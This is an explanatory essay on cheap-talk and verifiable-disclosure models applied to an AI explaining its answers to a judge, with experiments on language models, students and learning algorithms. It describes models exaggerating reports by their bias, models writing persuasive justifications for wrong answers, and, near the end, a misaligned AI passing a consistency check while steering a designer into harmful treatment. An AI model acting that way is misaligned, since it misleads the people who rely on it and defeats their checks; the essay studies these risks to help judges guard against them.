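# Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure when a more capable AI explains its answers to a judge

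## The judge's problem and the two kinds of explanation

Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure are two economic models of communication between a party that knows something and a party that has to decide without knowing it. In cheap talk, the informed party can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. In verifiable disclosure, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Economists developed both models around 1980, largely to understand markets and negotiations. Researchers now apply them to AI systems that answer questions their users cannot answer and then explain why the answer is right. For example, *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives a language model the informed party's role in a one-shot cheap-talk game, lets it write freely, and scores it against what the theory predicts.

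Such explanations pose a problem because they come from the same source as the answer. If that source gains from having its answer accepted, whether or not it is correct, a reader has to ask whether the source would have given the same explanation for a wrong answer.

### One answer and one decision

Suppose a company stores its records with a compression program, and one of its engineers asks an AI model whether the program ever damages a file. The model answers that the program does and that the company should stop using it, and adds a page of justification. The engineer could not have reached this answer alone and has no time to go through the code line by line. The model has done so and knows whether its answer is right.

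The judge is whoever decides whether to accept the answer. Here that is the engineer, but in some experiments it is a weaker AI. The state is the information that the model has and the judge lacks. Here the state is whether the answer is correct or wrong. In richer versions of the problem, the model has only the probability that its answer is correct, and that probability is the state.

Before reading the explanation, the judge assigns some probability, called the prior, to the answer being correct. If comparable answers from this model have been correct seven times in ten, the prior is 0.7. The posterior is the probability the judge assigns after reading the explanation.

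Accepting a correct answer gives the judge 1, because the company stops losing data. Accepting a wrong one costs 4, because the company throws out a sound program and pays for a replacement. Rejecting gives 0 in both states, since the payoffs count gains and losses from the point where the company carries on as before. If the judge puts probability p on the answer being correct, accepting it yields on average

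p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4.

This is zero at p = 0.8, the acceptance threshold, which is the lowest posterior at which accepting is no worse than rejecting. At the prior of 0.7, accepting would yield −0.5, so a judge with no further information rejects the answer and gets 0. The judge rejects it despite believing that it is probably right, because accepting a wrong answer loses four times as much as accepting a right one gains.

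### What an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it can improve a specified decision, compared with deciding on the prior alone. By that measure, no explanation can be worth more than 0.7 to the engineer. An engineer who knew the state for certain would accept in the seven cases out of ten where the answer is correct, gaining 1 each time, and reject in the rest, for an average of 0.7. Deciding on the prior alone gives 0.

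The ceiling depends on the decision and can be calculated before anyone writes an explanation. Guo and colleagues calculated it for a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. With the payoffs they chose, perfect use of the patient data was worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter more than the physician could get from the prior alone. When the ceiling is very low, there is little point in comparing explanations.

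An explanation adds value only if it can change the judge's decision. If it raises the judge's confidence from 0.70 to 0.78, the judge has learned something but still rejects the answer, so the payoff remains 0.

How far an explanation moves the judge depends on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this explanation if the answer is correct, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses the same ratio to sort signals. A signal that is equally probable in every state has a ratio of 1 and leaves every prior unchanged. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral. So a justification that the engineer would have received whether the answer was correct or wrong is neutral, regardless of its content.

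The engineer's prior odds are 7 to 3, and the threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the judge accepts only if the explanation has a likelihood ratio of at least 12/7, or about 1.7. The explanation appears with probability h when the answer is correct and probability w when it is wrong. If the judge accepts whenever the explanation appears and rejects otherwise, the average payoff is 0.7h − 1.2w. If this is negative, the judge does better to ignore the explanation, and its value is zero.

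| Explanation | h | w | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears whatever the state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Weakly informative | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Fairly informative | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.27 |
| Conclusive, available half the time | 0.5 | 0 | unlimited | 1 | 0.35 |
| Conclusive, always available | 1 | 0 | unlimited | 1 | 0.70 |

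The judge does better in the fourth row than in the third, even though the fourth row's explanation is missing from half of the cases in which the answer is correct. With these payoffs, the judge loses much more by accepting a wrong answer that comes with a convincing explanation than by missing a correct one.

To apply Bayes' rule, the judge also needs to know how often the same model writes equally good justifications for wrong answers. The judge may not know this, and the text of a justification doesn't show it. Guo and colleagues point out that someone who knows nothing about how predictions and explanations relate to the truth has no basis for appraising either. The judge can get some of this knowledge from past experience with the model and some from reasoning about what the model stands to gain, which is the main subject of the economic theory.

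### Help that carries no news

Explanations can also help by making information the judge already has easier to use. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed entirely from material the decision-maker already has adds nothing for an ideally rational reader, because at best it repeats that material. But people are not ideally rational, and the repetition can help them a good deal. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Highlighting the words that influenced a classifier's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is deceptive, so that gain must have another cause, perhaps closer reading. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were favourable, none of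 the explanations helped by more than about one point.

The two economic models leave out this kind of help because their judge already draws every inference that Bayes' rule allows and lacks only knowledge of the state. Applying them to the compression case requires treating whatever the judge cannot feasibly work out as unknown, because the engineer has the source code, and a reader with unlimited time could settle the matter from the code alone. Under this convention, a file that breaks the program gives the engineer new information, even though the fault was already in the code.

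### Why the model's interests matter

The likelihood ratio depends on what the model would have written in the other state, which in turn depends on what the model gains from. A conflict of interest is a difference between what the model gains from and what is good for the judge. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates its effect with a hiring example. A firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give an applicant, Sally, the job that fits her ability. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. In one version, Sally also prefers the job that fits her ability, so she tells Rayco the truth, Rayco believes her, and neither has a reason to act differently. In the other version, the demanding job pays better, and Sally prefers it whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally would now also say that her ability is high, so the same statement has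 a likelihood ratio of 1 and Rayco learns nothing from it.

The arrangement in the friendly version is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own and the listener's beliefs follow Bayes' rule. In the engineer's case, the judge reads explanations correctly given how the model behaves, and the model cannot do better by behaving differently given how the judge reads them. Equilibrium requires only this kind of consistency, so a game can have many equilibria. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that Rayco understood the code. They also stress that some equilibria are implausible forecasts of what people who share a language would do.

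Saying that a model has interests need not imply that it schemes, or has intentions at all. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the user as delegating a task to the AI, and attributes any defection by the AI to dispositions that come from its training data and fine-tuning. Such dispositions are enough for the judge's calculation. If training has rewarded a model for accepted answers, as it can when human or automated graders cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the model may write persuasive justifications in both states. The likelihood ratio then falls towards 1, whether or not the model has anything like a wish to deceive.

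### An assurance and a file

The model's page of justification might contain the sentence "I have traced every path through the code, and I am certain that it damages some files." It could also contain a particular file, with the remark that compressing and then unpacking it produces a different file.

A model can write the sentence as easily when its answer is wrong as when it is correct. The judge can learn something from it only if the model has a reason to withhold it when the answer is wrong. The file, by contrast, can be checked. The engineer can run the program on it and compare the result with the original, which takes a minute and no understanding of the code. If the program never damages a file, no such file exists, so the model cannot produce one, however much it would gain. In the table's terms, w is 0 and the posterior goes to 1.

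The sentence is cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds no one, and that the judge cannot check. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), the formal condition is that the message is irrelevant to payoffs. Farrell and Rabin call it a verbal confusion to conclude from the name, as some people do, that such talk must be worthless. The words have no direct effect on payoffs, but the listener's response to them does, so a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to be truthful.

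An explanation stays in this category however long or polished it is. A reader might take ten careful pages from a human expert as a sign of confidence because they took time to write, but a language model can produce ten pages with almost no effort. Hila makes the related point that AI output can look like competent work without being accurate, which leaves the user to check it.

The file belongs to verifiable disclosure, in which the informed party may withhold evidence but cannot fabricate it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, distinguishes claims that can be verified from those that cannot. A buyer can weigh a diamond or count the oranges in a box, but cannot check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because nobody has defined "best". Sellers in Grossman's analysis may still be vague.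 For example, the owner of a one-ounce diamond can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce. Milgrom also lets a salesman report or conceal each piece of data about a product, but never misreport it. Milgrom suggests that the rule could be enforced by a law on truth in advertising or by a product demonstration, and running the file is such a demonstration.

How much the model can disclose depends on the answer as well as the model's honesty. If the model had answered that the program never damages a file, no single file could have shown that this was true. The engineer would have needed a proof covering every possible input and a way to check the proof.

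### Where the two models came from

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each published a paper showing that, under certain conditions, a seller reveals everything because buyers are suspicious of silence. Economists call this argument unraveling. Grossman presents his main result as a generalisation of earlier work with Oliver Hart on takeover bids. A year later, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave cheap talk its standard form. It showed that an informed party whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey information, though only in coarse categories. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey had circulated a similar paper in 1981.

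*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes the two approaches as the extremes of a continuum. Lying is free at one end and impossible at the other. In most real situations, a sender can lie, but audits sometimes catch the lie or false evidence takes work to make. AI explanations often fall in the middle for another reason too, because one page can contain both a file the judge can run and a sentence the judge has to take on trust. *Verification Required* (2026) builds a game between two language models around this mixture, in which the receiver can check some of the sender's claims at a cost but cannot check others.

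## Cheap talk when interests partly agree

When a model's interests partly agree with the judge's, it does better if the judge relies on its answers more than is warranted, but also if the judge relies less on a doubtful answer than on a sound one. This gives the model a reason to hold back an assurance such as "I am certain" when an answer is doubtful. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn under such partial agreement. Deriving the result takes a few lines of algebra when all states are equally likely and each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it prefers.

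### The game

Suppose the engineer can now move any share a, from 0 to 1, of the company's records off the compression program, instead of having to accept or reject the answer outright. This share measures how far the judge relies on the model's answer. The model is less certain than before, and after reading the code it assigns a probability θ to its answer being correct. This probability is now the state, and the judge can't observe it. Before receiving any message, the judge considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

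The judge's loss is (a − θ)², so the judge wants to rely on the answer exactly as much as it is likely to be correct. This loss arises when the judge is scored by the squared gap between a and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average loss is then (a − θ)² + θ(1 − θ), and the judge's choice affects only the first term.

The model's loss is (a − θ − b)², so its ideal level of reliance is θ + b, where the bias b is the amount by which this exceeds the judge's ideal. With b = 0.12 and θ = 0.5, the judge's ideal a is 0.5 and the model's is 0.62. Communication is possible because both ideals rise with θ, which would not be true if the model's ideal were acceptance whatever the truth.

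### Why full honesty is not an equilibrium

Suppose the model always reports θ and the judge always sets a equal to the report. At θ = 0.5, an honest report gives the model a loss of 0.12², or 0.0144. Reporting 0.62 gets the model its preferred level of reliance and a loss of zero, so it exaggerates. The judge could subtract 0.12 from every report, but the model would then do best by reporting 0.74, and it would offset any larger correction by exaggerating more.

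Changing the language doesn't help, because if every state has its own message, in whatever code, the judge can work out the state and sets a equal to θ. The model at θ = 0.5 then gains by sending the message for θ = 0.62.

The argument requires that the model can exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that honesty can survive when there are only a few states. If neighbouring states are s apart, the smallest exaggeration moves the judge by s. When b is less than half of s, exaggerating leaves the judge further from the model's favourite than honesty does, so the model tells the truth. This matters for two experiments below, one with students and one with learning algorithms, which use only five and six states.

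### What the model can credibly convey

Of any two levels of reliance that the judge might choose in equilibrium, the model does better with the one closer to θ + b. It therefore steers the judge to the lower one when θ is below some cutoff and to the higher one when θ is above it. Since this holds for every pair, the states divide into intervals, and all the states in one interval are pooled, meaning that they lead to the same level of reliance. The judge learns from the model's message only which interval θ is in.

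The bias determines where the intervals end. Let one interval run from x to y and the next from y to z. When the judge learns that θ is in an interval, the best choice of a is the interval's midpoint, so the two messages lead to (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2. A model whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between them. Otherwise, states just to one side of y would switch messages. Its favourite, y + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

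y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4.

Rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If two adjacent intervals were equally long, their boundary y would be halfway between their midpoints, and a model at y, whose ideal reliance is y + b, would do better with the upper message. Lengthening the upper interval raises its midpoint until the upper message produces more reliance than is ideal for the model at y.

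The intervals must fit between 0 and 1. If there are N of them and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they add up to

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The most that can fit is the largest whole number below

½ + ½√(1 + 2/b).

Two intervals are possible only if 4b is less than 1. When b is 1/4 or more, a single interval covers every state, so the judge learns nothing and sets a to 0.5 whatever the model writes. This is called babbling, and it happens even though both sides still want more reliance on better answers.

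### The case b = 0.12

With b = 0.12, the formula gives 2.6, so at most two intervals fit. The lower one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. The model can convey whether θ is below or above 0.26, and the judge sets a to 0.13 if it is below and 0.63 if it is above. When θ is exactly 0.26, the model's preferred a is 0.38, halfway between the judge's two choices.

The judge's mean squared error is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, without any message. With a bias of 0.12, the message therefore removes more than half of the error. Bad news places θ in a range of width 0.26, while good news leaves a range of width 0.74 that runs from weak answers to certain ones. The good-news range is this wide because a model with a weak answer would also send any message that indicated a stronger one.

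The model loses from this too. Its average loss is the judge's error plus b², or 0.0496. If it could commit to honesty before seeing the code, that loss would fall to 0.0144. But once it has observed θ, it gains by exaggerating, and the judge knows this.

A similar problem arises when the judge is an engineer who can only accept or reject. Suppose accepting benefits the judge when θ is above 0.8, as in the earlier example, and benefits the model when θ is above 0.68. In one equilibrium, the model recommends acceptance whenever θ is above 0.68. The average θ in that range is 0.84, so the judge follows the recommendation. With the earlier payoffs and every θ equally likely, the advice is worth 0.064 to the judge, compared with 0.1 for fully honest advice. If the model's threshold were below 0.6, the average would be below 0.8 and the judge would ignore the recommendation.

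### Babbling and longer explanations

Babbling is an equilibrium for every b, including zero. If the judge ignores all messages, the model has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the judge is right to ignore them. An equilibrium also exists for each number of intervals up to the maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that these equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

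The theory therefore limits what the judge can learn but doesn't guarantee that the judge learns that much. One reason to expect the most informative equilibrium is that, as Crawford and Sobel showed under some further assumptions, both sides prefer it before the model learns the state. Wolitzky also describes a later test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which an equilibrium fails if a sender in the lowest state would reveal itself if it could. With b = 0.12, the best a for a model at θ = 0 is 0.12. Babbling fails the test because it gives 0.5, which is further from 0.12 than the 0 the model would get by admitting that its answer is worthless. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives 0.13, so the model has nothing to gain from admitting it.

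A longer explanation adds no intervals. There are far more ten-page texts than sentences, but in equilibrium each text leads the judge to one of the same few levels of reliance. For b = 0.12, a third interval is impossible because the lowest one would need a length of about −0.15. Suppose an especially thorough text persuaded the judge to rely on the answer at 0.9. Every model with θ above 0.645 would prefer that text to the one that yields 0.63. The average θ among those models is only 0.82, so 0.9 would be too high. Detail can still help if the judge can check it, but then it is no longer cheap talk.

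### Language models in the same game

*Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight language models as the informed party in this game. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the model's own goal, as a formula or in words, and asked for one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The study used 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt wording, for a total of 39,569 calls.

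The researchers used a statistical rule as the judge, rather than a person or an AI. They fitted the rule to predict the state from the message, and treated its prediction as the judge's action. They measured how much the messages revealed by normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the state that a message removes. It is 0 for babbling and 1 for full revelation. The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

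| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Judge's error in that equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. Most of them reported the true state plus their bias. Given a state of 0.5 and a bias of 0.12, such a model writes 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or that honesty was important.

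I would be a mistake to call this honesty.

A report of 0.62 is false when the true value is 0.5, and it is the report that works best on a judge who believes every number. It does no harm to a judge who knows the bias and subtracts it. A judge in this game does better with a model that exaggerates predictably than with one that plays the equilibrium. Even a judge who believes every number has an error of at most b², or 0.0144, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

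The pattern resembles a result of Kartik's for a version of the game in which lying lowers the sender's payoff. The sender almost always claims a higher state than the true one, and the listener can correct for much of the exaggeration, although the sender still uses the same message for some of the highest states. Training may have given language models something like this penalty for lying. But if so, the appeal to honesty would probably have made more difference than it did.

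The design also removed the models' incentive to be vague. The researchers fitted the judge's rule to the messages each model had sent, so the rule automatically corrected any constant exaggeration. Against this judge, at b = 0.12, a model's loss is 0.0144 if it states the truth plus the bias and 0.0496 if it uses the two-interval strategy. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness would reduce their loss.

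### Telling the models how many intervals there are

In another condition, the researchers told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals and how many there are. They checked whether each message stated a correct interval containing the true state. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

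This does not establish that the reasoning models derived the intervals, because the formula is standard and very likely in their training data. As a control, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was two too high, so no equilibrium with that many intervals exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9".

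Following the correct hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as one would expect against a judge that corrects for exaggeration. Without the hint, none of the reasoning models played the equilibrium. They correctly gave both sides' favourite actions in 41 of 45 test questions, so misunderstanding the payoffs does not explain this failure.

The hint also exposed a flaw in the original scoring. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the researchers' first statistical rule classed it as using only two intervals because the rule converted "Interval 7" to 7 and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" to 0.51, then put both on the same scale. The researchers found the error by reading the intervals directly from the text. A judge who misunderstands how a model encodes information can likewise miss what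 its messages clearly contain.

### People also reveal too much

People playing this game also reveal more than the theory allows, though less uniformly. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had UCLA students play it. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9, and the sender wanted that number to exceed the state by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two students played each other more than once.

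As the gap between the players' interests grew, the correlation between state and message fell from 0.92 to 0.90, then 0.73, then 0.39. In the most informative equilibrium, it would have been 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The language-model study had no condition like the last one. Its largest bias was 0.12, well below the 0.25 at which all communication should end.

In that condition, the extra information did not help the receivers. They earned 65.8 points on average, but would have earned about 71.6 if they had ignored every message and chosen 5. They trusted the messages too much. Senders reported 9 in 332 of 580 rounds, and in those rounds the true state averaged 6.0 while the receivers' choices averaged 6.6. A judge can therefore do worse with informative messages than with none.

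Cai and Wang attribute the results to differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. Other senders report the number they want the receiver to choose, which is the best reply to a receiver who believes them, and some receivers subtract the sender's bias. About three quarters of the students fitted one of the types in this scheme. The language models' habit of stating the truth plus their bias matches the behavior of senders who report the number they want chosen, which is one step beyond telling the truth.

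The students did not get closer to equilibrium with practice over 31 rounds. Over-communication also did not shrink when senders had only imperfect information, which counts against the idea that receivers were deferring to an expert. But over-communication doesn't always last. In an experiment in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences addressed one receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down.

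### When the bias is in the rewards

When a model's bias comes only from its prompt, the model has not been rewarded in training for acting on it, so its behaviour may mostly reflect what it learned on other tasks. Experiments with learning algorithms cover the opposite case, in which the algorithm starts with no prior training and learns only from a biased reward.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let two such algorithms learn the game together, one as sender and one as receiver. Each kept a table of how well every option had done so far and chose the best one more often as learning went on. The game had six states, 0.2 apart, so full honesty was an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, and babbling was the only equilibrium above 0.3. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels.

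Nearly all runs settled at or close to an equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the algorithms reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Giving the sender nine messages instead of six slowed the learning and changed little else, which fits the theoretical result that extra messages add no intervals. In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver ended up worse off than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

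Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, changed the receiver in this set-up and got a very different result. Their sender also learns from rewards, but their receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds to it perfectly. They proved that, once the bias is large enough to matter, learning never settles at any equilibrium. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states share a message, while the sender's messages for the lower states keep changing. In each lower state, the sender switches to a message it had been using for a higher state, the receiver adjusts, and the process repeats. The messages are still informative enough that both sides do better than in the best equilibrium.

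The judge's knowledge of the sender's code probably explains much of this. In both this study and *Truthful AI Advisors*, the judge knows accurately what each message currently means, and learns more than equilibrium allows. A person reading an AI's explanation doesn't have that knowledge. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a judge who adapts more slowly than the sender would learn less, and that communication might even collapse into babbling, but they have not tested this.

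A bias from training is also harder to correct because nobody has written it down. Suppose a model reports the truth plus its bias, and the judge knows only that the bias is either 0 or 0.24, with equal probability. If the model reports 0.62, the truth is either 0.62 or 0.38. The judge's best choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.12 in both cases. If the prompt had stated a bias of 0.12, the judge could have subtracted it and made no error.

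The high figures for language models therefore come from models that were given an interest and faced a judge who could correct for it. They are weak evidence about a model whose training rewarded it for being relied on. The learning algorithms suggest that such training can reduce messages to the coarse intervals that the theory predicts, but those algorithms are small tables with no language and no prior training towards honesty. A direct test would train a language model on a biased reward and give its messages to a judge who does not know the bias.

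## When the model only wants its answer accepted

The partial communication described so far depends on the model's payoff being highest at a lower level of reliance for a weak answer than for a strong one. A model trained only to have its answers accepted may not have such payoffs. Suppose the engineer is again deciding whether to accept a single answer, and the model observes whether it is correct. The model gets 1 if the engineer accepts and 0 if the engineer rejects, whether or not the answer is correct. The engineer still gains 1 by accepting a correct answer and loses 4 by accepting a wrong one. The prior probability that the answer is correct is still 0.7, and the acceptance threshold is still 0.8.

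The model's answer is correct in seven cases out of ten. In those cases both the model and the engineer would gain if the engineer accepted it, but cheap talk cannot secure any of that gain.

### Why no message helps the judge

In any equilibrium, the judge accepts with some probability α(m) after reading message m. The model's average payoff from sending m is α(m), whether its answer is correct or wrong.

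1. The model sends only messages that win acceptance as often as any message can. Call this highest probability A. If one message did better than another, a model with a wrong answer would send it too, and no model would send the weaker one.
2. The judge therefore accepts correct answers with probability A and wrong answers with the same probability A. The judge's average payoff is 0.7 × A − 0.3 × 4A = −0.5A.
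3. The judge can get 0 by rejecting everything. In equilibrium the judge never settles for less, so A must be 0.

With a prior of 0.9, the payoff in the second step would be 0.5A, and the judge would accept every answer. In both cases the judge acts as if the model had written nothing.

The same argument covers a judge who chooses a degree of reliance. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) describes an official who advises a politician and wants the politician's action to be as high as possible whatever the facts. If two messages led to different actions, the official would always send the one that led to the higher action, so the one-shot game has only babbling equilibria.

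Messages can still carry information that doesn't change the judge's decision. Suppose one message leaves the posterior at 0.75 and another at 0.60, and the judge rejects the answer after both. The model then has no reason to prefer either message and might use them truthfully. Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture slides on cheap talk give a similar case, in which senders in extreme states say "tea" and those in middling states say "coffee". The listener learns something, but the best estimate of the state stays the same. Even this information disappears if the model is unsure of the judge's threshold, because any rise in the posterior then improves the chance of acceptance, and a model with a wrong answer copies the message that produces the higher posterior.

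The proof does not require the model to be indifferent to the truth. Suppose the model gains 1 when the judge accepts a correct answer and only 0.1 when the judge accepts a wrong one. Its payoff from message m is α(m) if its answer is correct and 0.1α(m) if it is wrong, so the same messages maximise both. Training that only rewards correct answers more highly therefore leaves the result unchanged. The model will hold back an endorsement only if having a wrong answer accepted is worse for it than having it rejected.

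### Detail, fluency and stated confidence

The judge might accept only answers that come with ten pages of fluent justification and a stated confidence of at least 95%. A capable model can meet that standard whether its answer is right or wrong, so the judge's posterior stays at 0.7 and the judge should abandon the rule.

Penalizing the model for writing does not change this if each message carries the same penalty whether the answer is correct or wrong. If the penalty for message m is c(m), the model's payoff is α(m) − c(m) in both states, so any text worth writing for a correct answer is equally worth writing for a wrong one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) note in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that a penalty that is the same for every message has no effect on equilibrium. A penalty that rises with length can make the model write less, but it does so in both states.

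The one exception requires an exact tie. Suppose producing an exhaustive write-up lowers the model's utility by exactly 1, the same amount that acceptance raises it. The model then gains nothing from the write-up, whether its answer is correct or wrong, and it might happen to produce one only when the answer is correct. If the write-up lowered its utility by 0.99 instead, a model with a wrong answer would do strictly better by producing one too.

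The judge needs a text that costs the model more to write when its answer is wrong. *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2025) calls message costs "money burning" if they are the same in every state and "signalling" if they differ between states. If a text costs 0.2 when the answer is correct and 1.5 when it is wrong, only a model with a correct answer will write it to win an acceptance worth 1.

Detailed explanations from a weak model may work this way, because a long argument for a false conclusion tends to run into contradictions that take effort to hide. A more capable model can hide them with less effort. Once the cost for a wrong answer falls below 1, the judge can no longer tell from the text whether the answer is right. So a judge who learned from older models that careful explanations usually come with correct answers may be wrong about a newer one.

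### A model that may be honest

The judge may believe that some models are honest even when honesty is not to their advantage. Let h now be the probability that the model is honest, meaning that it endorses a correct answer and withdraws a wrong one. With probability 1 − h, the model is interested and endorses its answer whether it is correct or wrong. Suppose that honest and interested models are equally likely to have a correct answer.

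The judge sees an endorsement whenever the answer is correct, which has probability 0.7. The judge also sees one when the answer is wrong and the model is not honest, which has probability 0.3(1 − h). By Bayes' rule, the posterior after an endorsement is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − h)).

This is at least 0.8 when 0.3(1 − h) is no more than 0.175, so h must be at least 5/12, or about 0.42. Above that level, the judge accepts endorsed answers and gets 0.7 − 4 × 0.3(1 − h), or 1.2h − 0.5.

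| Probability of honesty h | Posterior after an endorsement | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 (just under) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

At h = 0.5, the value of 0.10 is the average of the judge's gain of 0.7 per answer from an honest model and loss of 0.5 per answer from an interested one. If thousands of engineers rely on the same model, they share a single draw, so they may all lose together.

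Below 5/12, the judge rejects every answer, including correct ones from honest models. An honest model cannot prevent this by saying it is honest, because an interested model can say the same thing.

The required probability of honesty also depends on the question, and it is higher where the model is more often wrong. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the prior odds to the threshold odds, which here is 1 − (7/3)/4, or about 0.42. If only three in ten comparable answers were correct, h would have to be at least 0.89.

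Much less honesty is needed when interests are partly aligned. Wolitzky describes a result of Chen, Kartik and Sobel for the Crawford–Sobel game, in which a vanishingly small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver credulous helps to select an informative equilibrium. This works only if higher states also lead to higher messages, and higher messages to higher actions. But that game already has an informative equilibrium. When a model always wants its answer accepted, all the information has to come from the honest models.

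The h in these formulas describes what the model does when its answer is wrong. A model that admits simple slips but defends its harder errors may look honest overall and still have a low h on the question at hand. A judge can estimate h from past answers only if someone has found out which of them were wrong. A judge who overestimates h and accepts endorsements when it is really 0.3 loses an average of 0.14 per answer.

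### Giving an AI of unknown alignment less to decide

A judge who is unsure of a model's honesty can also limit how much of the decision the model influences. Fudenberg and Liang (*Friend or Foe*, 2025) calculate how much influence to allow when an AI either shares the decision-maker's aims or wants the decision-maker to do as badly as possible.

In their model, a designer decides which patients should get a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who does not. The designer chooses which patient attributes to show the AI, and the AI reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The designer knows what share of all patients need treatment, so the AI's report has to match that share.

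An AI can pass this check while badly misleading the designer. Suppose an attribute separates the 40% of patients who need treatment from the 60% who don't. If the AI reports this, the designer gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report passes the check because two thirds of 60% is also 40%. The designer then treats the whole larger group, in which nobody needs treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient.

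The designer can reduce the risk by showing the AI an attribute that picks out only a small group. If 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute isolates 10% of all patients, the AI can cause harm only within that 10%. It cannot persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because at most a third of them need treatment. The designer can therefore gain or lose at most 0.1 per patient.

Whether such a limit is worthwhile depends on the chance that the AI is misaligned. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, possible gains and losses grow at the same rate, so the designer should allow full use of the AI if misalignment is less likely than not and exclude it if misalignment is more likely than not. When 40% need treatment and the chance of misalignment is between a third and a half, the designer does best between these extremes, with an attribute that isolates just under 20%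 of patients.

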